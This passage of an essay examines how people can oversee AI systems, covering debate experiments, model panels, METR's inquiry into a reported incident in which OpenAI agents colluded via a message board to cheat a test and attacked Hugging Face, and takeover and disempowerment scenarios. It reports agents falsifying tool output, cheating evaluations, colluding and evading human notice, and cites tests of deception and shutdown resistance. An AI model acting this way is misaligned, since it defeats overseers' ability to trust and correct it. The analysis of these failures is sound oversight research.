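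However, a more varied panel of models is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same cases, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of cases, the mixed panel did best.

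Voting produced modest gains on *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, but it can also be worse than trusting one model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the vote often failed to pick out a correct answer that was available. Debate is an attempt to help a person pick out that answer.

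### Debate before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides which is right. The method suits cases in which a person couldn't find a flaw alone but can check one once it is pointed out. For example, one model might argue to a clerk that an invoice is genuine because it matches an order. The other might point out that the supplier's bank account details changed on Tuesday, which the clerk can check by phoning the supplier.

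A person who uses a single model has no such opponent, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse under consultancy than under debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

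In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people without expertise in the subject judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies defended opposite statements about a scientific or technical development, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser produced no gain.

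The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the result shows that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. But the judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% accuracy is only a little better than chance. The 507 participants were also split across five experiments, so each result rests on far fewer people. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged each debate and the researchers weighted their votes.

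Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

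The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues say five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but checking claims would matter in the accounts office too. A clerk with four seconds per payment can't phone the supplier, so she would have to trust one model over the other without checking.

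Neither experiment used models from rival companies. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, and in each pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, all the models came from one developer. The experiments show that assigning models to oppose each other can help, but not that competition between companies will lead models to do so. Elasky and colleagues also cite research in which debate and three other oversight methods worked less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

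### Whether a rival would report the fault

Competition gives a company a reason to expose its rival's flaws, but the company's model does the reviewing, and the model has no financial stake in the company. Whether it reports a forged invoice depends on its training and the customer's instructions. The developer may train it to find faults because customers will pay for that. But customers need to be able to tell a thorough reviewer from one that only sounds thorough, and one of the few ways to do this is to plant forged invoices and see whether the model reports them.

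Commercial interest could also produce false accusations. A supplier may win a contract if its model convinces the accounts office that a competitor's agent is unsafe. The clerk therefore needs evidence she can check as well as a verdict.

Collusion is a different danger, in which the checker notices a fault but hides it to serve an aim it shares with the system it is checking. The clerk can't tell collusion from an ordinary shared mistake, since both models approve the payment in either case. Planted invoices also help less, because colluding systems could report only the planted ones if they could tell them from real ones.

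Collusion seems harder between models from different companies than between copies of one model, because rival models are trained differently and may have no way to communicate. But their training could still be similar enough to give them similar aims, and agents that do business with one another need to exchange messages.

Copies of one company's models have already worked together to break rules. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in a test, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a person, according to an unsigned explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*. These agents weren't rivals, so the case is little evidence of how a competitor's model would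 have behaved, but it is a reason not to assume that one agent among many will warn people.

### The case for many powerful systems

Some writers argue that several powerful AI systems would be safer than one because they would restrain one another. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers several systems more likely than a single dominant one, partly because physical limits on hardware should slow self-improvement enough for rivals to keep up. If one system began to dominate, others could form a coalition against it. People could also learn from failures and correct later systems, whereas a single dominant system would need the right aims from the start. Millidge cautions that competition could erode the systems' values and that the systems might fail to coordinate.

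The forum essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would spend less on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a whole ecosystem would, so an AI system could deceive the single organisation more easily. Members of the public tinkering with released models have often found problems that internal tests missed.

The essay also concedes that many groups could gain the means to launch catastrophic attacks, that any of the powerful systems might attempt a takeover, and that competition could trap everyone in an outcome nobody wants. It aims to show that people have neglected the multipolar case, not that this case is necessarily better.

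The value of having many models check one another depends on how much they differ. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) illustrate the value of dissent with research on stomach ulcers. An influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. If ten leading models all favour the acid explanation, asking each of them won't keep the bacterial one under consideration. Thousands of users with different purposes may provide more variety than ten similar models.

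A balance of power between AI systems might also leave people out. In the eighteenth century, Prussia, Russia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland. Rival AI systems could likewise prevent any one of them from dominating without preserving people's right to approve or refuse what they do. People would need some power of their own, such as control over the computers that run the systems.

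### What people decided in METR's investigation

In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, people needed AI to read AI's records. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote METR's full report (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents did and reasoned. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the report's opening, republished by beSpacific (2026). Even if all three had spent eight hours a day only reading, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript.

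Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. They found AI agents unreliable at this work, but wrote that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

The reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was far from a rival, since it had taken part in the attack itself. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie.

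The main fault they described was gullibility. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. A competitor's model might have been harder to mislead, or the same persuasive text might have misled it too. The investigation can't show which of these is true. A laboratory may also refuse to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning.

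People still chose which questions to put to the AI reader, which passages to read themselves and what to conclude. But OpenAI set the scope, limiting the inquiry mostly to one week in July and excluding questions such as how well its safeguards had worked.

The investigators could check a positive finding by opening the transcript. For example, they found that agents had deliberately falsified their tools' output in more than 7% of the transcripts. A person who read 100 transcripts at random would almost certainly find such a case, and could then judge whether the AI reader had described it correctly.

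Rare events are much harder to check. *The Hugging Face Incident* gives three quotations in which agents asked themselves whether to warn people. If three of the 1,300 transcripts contained such a passage, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one. So when an AI reader reports finding no warning to a person anywhere in the records, the investigators largely have to trust its search.

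A second model from another company would be most useful when the first has searched a text and found nothing, because people can check any passage the second one finds. If the second also finds nothing, people have to decide how confident to be that there is nothing to find. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that the two failed searches justify less confidence than two independent ones would.

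## What people could still decide over AGI and superintelligence

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could judge any transcript they read, but they did not have time to read them all. People who oversee AGI would often have the same problem. Because AGI only matches skilled people, a skilled person with enough time could follow its reasoning and spot a bad plan. A superintelligence's reasoning might be too hard for people to follow, even with extra time.

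### AGI and the shortage of time

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a future AI system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down. Its developer can run millions of copies at once. These figures are his expectations rather than measurements, but they give an idea of the scale of the problem.

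An hour-long human review is equivalent to about four days for a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person. Suppose a system must stop for an hour-long review each time it finishes work that would take a person 40 hours. At 10 times human speed, it would work for four hours between reviews and be idle 20% of the time, while at 100 times human speed it would work for 24 minutes between reviews and be idle 71% of the time. It could do other tasks while it waits, as long as they don't depend on the result of the review.

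The number of copies also matters. Suppose a million copies each make one important decision a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review each decision. The reviews would take about 167,000 hours a day, or full-time work for about 21,000 people. If each copy worked 100 times faster and made 100 such decisions a day, the reviews would require about 2.1 million people. But if an automated rule referred only one decision in 1,000 to a person, about 2,100 reviewers would be enough. People could therefore still approve the most important decisions of a huge AGI workforce, but they would depend on the rule that selects those decisions, so writing and testing it might matter more than any single approval.

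In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, imagines a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark of Anthropic explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff mean well, but find bureaucratic ways around her so that the company doesn't have to keep waiting.

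A person running a company of AI systems would struggle more with its speed than its size. While the head of a company with 100,000 human employees sits in a one-hour meeting, they do 100,000 hours of work. She can cope because they work in parallel, so no project gets more than an hour ahead of her. An AI system working at 100 times human speed could advance one project by two and a half working weeks in that hour, with each decision building on the last. If the person in charge then objects to the first decision, the company may have to scrap all the later ones.

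John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that developers build a limit on autonomy into the models. The AI would have to ask for a person's approval before a consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than just click to approve, so the AI might need to teach her the background and then quiz her.

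This would be much closer to effective oversight than a click, and it could work with AGI because a person can learn what she needs to know. But a four-hour lesson would take up about 17 days of working time for a system running at 100 times human speed. Schulman expects a lot of pressure to remove the limit because it slows things down. He is more worried that regulators would use it to stop AI from doing useful work, and compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He calls the proposal preliminary and offers no test of whether people who pass the quiz catch more bad actions.

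### Superintelligence and the failure of judgement

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger name three abilities people need when they delegate to an AI system. People need to be able to understand how the system works and what it will do (comprehension), tell it what to do (instruction), and keep or regain control of the situation when the other two abilities fail, for example by unplugging the system (control).

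Superintelligence first threatens people's ability to understand what they are approving. An overseer could pass Schulman's quiz and still approve a disaster, because the quiz tests whether she understood an explanation written by the system asking for approval. If the explanation left out the one fact that mattered, she might not know enough to notice.

People would also find it harder to instruct a superintelligence. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects it to have options that people could never have imagined and that barely fit human concepts. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he asks how ants could have aligned people with the interests of ants. Ants might have asked for food and undisturbed nests, but they could not have asked people to avoid a pesticide, because they have no concept of one. People who write limits for a superintelligence may likewise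 leave out the most important danger.

A person could keep the power to refuse without being able to use it well. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 plans are harmful and the overseer can't tell which. If she rejects 100 plans at random, she stops one harmful plan on average, along with 99 good ones. She could be sure of stopping all the harm only by rejecting everything, which would make the system useless.

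Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. A person with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, although finding the two numbers might take a powerful computer. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line. A superintelligence could therefore do a lot of work that people can verify, but only where people can say exactly what counts as success. They could not confirm by calculation, for example, that a plan to reorganise a hospital will be good for its patients.

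In experiments so far, oversight has generally become less reliable as the ability gap between overseer and system has widened. None of these experiments included a superintelligence, so predictions about a very large gap are extrapolated from smaller ones.

### What shareholders rely on

Shareholders govern companies whose work they cannot do. A shareholder in a jet-engine maker may not know how to design a turbine blade, but she can help choose the directors, vote on a merger and receive a share of the profits. People could perhaps set goals for a superintelligence in the same way.

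*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this comparison. It treats control as setting and achieving goals, which does not require the power to dictate what other things do. On this view, a shareholder who wants safe engines and a steady dividend is in control if she gets them, even if she never understands how a turbine blade works. But she also needs some way to find out whether the engines are safe.

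Shareholders have at least four protections, and each would work differently with AI in charge of the company:

| Protection | With AGI in charge | With a superintelligence in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Works if auditors check often enough | People can count cash and stock, but may not be able to judge plans |
| Courts | Can penalise the owner or operator, but slowly | Judges may not understand the evidence |
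| Dismissal | Works if a replacement is ready | People may not know when to use it, or the system may prevent it |
| Managers of comparable ability | Skilled people and other AI systems | Only other AI systems |

Audits and courts are less effective when an AI system works much faster than people. A system that works 100 times faster does a century of work between annual audits. To check it after each year's worth of work, auditors would have to return about every three and a half days. During a two-year lawsuit, it would do 200 years of work. Courts also influence human managers because managers fear prison or ruin. It is unclear whether an AI system would respond to either threat, but its owner would, which is a reason to hold the owner liable.

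Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive without closing the company, because a deputy can take over the next morning, but dismissing an AI system might stop the business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Having many rival models helps, because a hospital can keep a second supplier's agent ready, test it every month, and switch to it if the first has to be shut down. If the hospital uses one agent for everything to save money, shutting that agent down may disrupt care too badly to be a realistic option.

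The other protections depend on the fourth. An auditor can question a finance director because she knows accounting as well as he does, and a board can judge a strategy because some of its members have run companies. Even so, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid large debts, and the company collapsed in 2001. If trained accountants can miss what other accountants have done, people would be much less likely to catch what a far more capable system has done.

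*High level hopes for AI alignment* repeats an analogy by Ajeya Cotra in which this protection is missing. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to guide her. She must hire an adult to run the company and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where she will live. She legally owns the company, but a candidate who flatters her may do better in an interview than one who would serve her well.

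One proposed remedy is to give AI systems duties like those of a lawyer or financial adviser. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for systems that are loyal to people's interests, are open about their actions and obtain informed consent for important decisions. It also proposes giving operators advanced forecasts of the possible consequences of those decisions. For human professionals, such duties work partly because others in the profession can recognise a breach. For example, a patient can consent to an operation she couldn't perform herself, and another surgeon can later tell her whether the first one lied about the risks.

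People could keep close to a shareholder's authority over AGI, though they would need faster audits and a replacement ready to take over. To oversee a superintelligence, they would have to rely on other AI systems as auditors and advisers, which might share its mistakes or help hide them.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People have an advantage over a system that lacks one of these. They can predict the field in which a narrow system will act. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best Go players but could do nothing else. People can also wait for a system with little autonomy to stop, and they can often outwit a less intelligent one. They have none of these advantages over a system with all three properties at or above the top human level. Aguirre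 thinks people should not build such a system until they know how to control it.

*Control Inversion* lists what Aguirre thinks meaningful control requires. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they could not do this with a superintelligence:

- Control would set people against a faster and more capable opponent.
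- Even if the system were perfectly aligned with human wishes, the gap in speed and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless.
- Competition and the economic benefits of delegation would weaken the controls.

The second reason matters most for a system that obeys. The slow chief executive's staff may share all her aims and still bring her only a few simplified choices, because a fuller account would take her months to read. She would still make the final decision, but her staff would have made most of the other decisions while preparing those choices.

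Aguirre's case rests partly on evidence that current models have deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, and that competition has already pushed some human review aside. Clark finds the argument harder to dismiss because problems that Aguirre and others warned about for years have now appeared in deployed systems. This evidence is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show how often a much more capable system would deceive people, or whether better controls would keep up. The claim that control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable is an extrapolation from these results and from theory.

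Aguirre accepts that people might control a superintelligence if developers expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that it had certain properties, though he says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. According to *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, such a guarantee would include a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but not of anything like a large AI model.

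The rate at which agents break their limits would have to be very low. Anthropic's monitor checked a billion or more decisions in August. Over that many decisions, agents that break their limits once in a million actions would do so at least 1,000 times.

Aguirre's main policy proposal is to set hard limits on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. A limit on running speed would help people keep up. An hour of human review would equal two hours of thinking time for a system limited to twice human speed, compared with about four days for one running 100 times as fast as a person. But any company or country that ignored the limit would gain a large advantage, so the limit would have to be enforced, unlike a voluntary pause. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

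Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, reply that being capable doesn't by itself give an AI power. About 70 scientists who worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition in July 1945 asking for conditions on its use, but the decision was made by politicians who understood the weapon far less well. Some sceptics add that people who reason exceptionally well don't seem to have a clear advantage as chief executives or political leaders.

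This evidence comes from differences between people, which may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence. The scientists also couldn't copy themselves a million times or think 100 times faster than the president. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates whether AI systems would gain power from whether people would lose theirs. He defines power as things that help with a wide range of aims, such as money. An AI system could earn a lot of money for its owner while the owner kept the right to spend it. Capable AI systems therefore gain power only if they take it or people hand it over, and companies have commercial reasons to hand it over.

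### Losing influence to systems that obey

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies automate their management as well as their production. They trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The process is "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system, so if one company drops out, another takes its business.

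People could lose control of automated companies even if every company obeys its owners, because companies that each serve their own shareholders can together use resources against those shareholders' interests. Suppose 1,000 automated companies can each earn an extra $1 million by polluting a river, and each company's pollution does $5 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. The owners of a single company gain $1 million and bear only $5,000 of the damage it does, so they approve. When every company does the same, each company's owners bear $5 million of damage and are $4 million worse off.

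In this example, every AI system did what its owners wanted, and a person approved each plan. More approvals would not have helped, because any company that stopped alone would have lost $995,000. Governments already handle this kind of problem by banning or taxing the pollution. People can therefore keep control if governments understand the damage and still answer to the people who suffer it.

The idea of gradual disempowerment casts doubt on that last condition. People influence society through their votes and purchases, but also because institutions need them. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers to obey orders, companies need staff, and all of these people can refuse or leave. As AI replaces this labour, people may keep their votes but lose much of the influence that came from being needed.

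If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and half of all workers strike for a month, it loses about 3.3% of its annual revenue, which is a good reason to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it about 0.4%. Losses of human influence may also reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape culture and politics.

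Evidence from oil states supports part of this argument. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many are also less answerable to them. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, so the outcome also depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. No country has yet run its economy, government and army with little human labour, so the argument's conclusion about a whole society is extrapolation.

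Defenders of human control reply that owners keep their legal rights. The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner can sell it, restrict it or switch it off. Owners therefore have more legal power over an AI system than over a human employee, who can resign and join a competitor. But legal rights depend on people and institutions to enforce them, and the eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy could lose control of her company despite having every legal right to it. Even if people stay in the loop, they could be just a few hundred shareholders who control very powerful systems while most people have no say.

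Another reply is that institutions adapt. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians try hard to please them because they vote. Influence can outlast economic usefulness when institutions protect it. It is less clear that institutions would protect a whole population that they no longer needed. Institutions also adapt slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its duties for high-risk systems still do not apply.

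### Containing a system that nobody supervises

Even if most companies and governments kept control of their AI, one might not. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) ask whether AI systems that obey people could stop one that was trying to take over. They focus on systems capable enough to make a takeover possible.

A defending AI system has to obey the law because its owner is liable for what it does, while an attacking system can break into servers, steal money to hire people and manipulate anyone useful to it. Hugging Face had a similar disadvantage during an attack, when closed models' guardrails blocked its request for help.

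Barten and Martin consider who might operate the defending system. A security company would have few legal options outside its clients' own servers. The police could act only on their own territory, and only after the attacker broke a law. An army or secret service could act abroad, but the target country might treat this as an act of war. The attacking system's owner might also object, because he doesn't think it is dangerous or he wants it to take over.

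The defenders would also have advantages, such as lawful access to money and staff, public trust and help from the authorities. They could build several layers of protection, which engineers call the Swiss cheese model because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. If each of three independent layers misses 20% of attacks, only 0.8% get through all three.

The layers help less if the attacker can choose where to strike. Barten and Martin argue that if victory in a single field, such as hacking or biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, then one undefended field is enough for the whole defence to fail. Suppose there are five such fields, each with the same three layers. An attacker that tries all five has about a 3.9% chance of succeeding in at least one. Over 20 such independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 55%. These numbers are illustrative,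 but they show why a defence that nearly always works may not be enough if many people can run a dangerous system.

Barten and Martin judge that attackers now have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber security, but they call these estimates speculative. They conclude that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so people could face an existential threat even if developers learned to make AI systems obey. Barten says AI helped with about half of the text. Seth Herd, a reader, thinks defences in these areas could hold against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents new methods of attack. He expects them to add months or years of safety.

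Waiting for human approval puts defenders at a further disadvantage. If a defending system has to wait an hour for permission, an attacker working at 100 times human speed gets the equivalent of about four days to spread. People could avoid this delay by deciding in advance what the defending system may do alone, just as regulators set the rules for pausing share trading before a crash begins. For example, people could let the system disconnect a suspicious server immediately, because a false alarm would only take a website offline for a few hours. They could still require a person's approval before it attacks a computer in another country, which could start a war.
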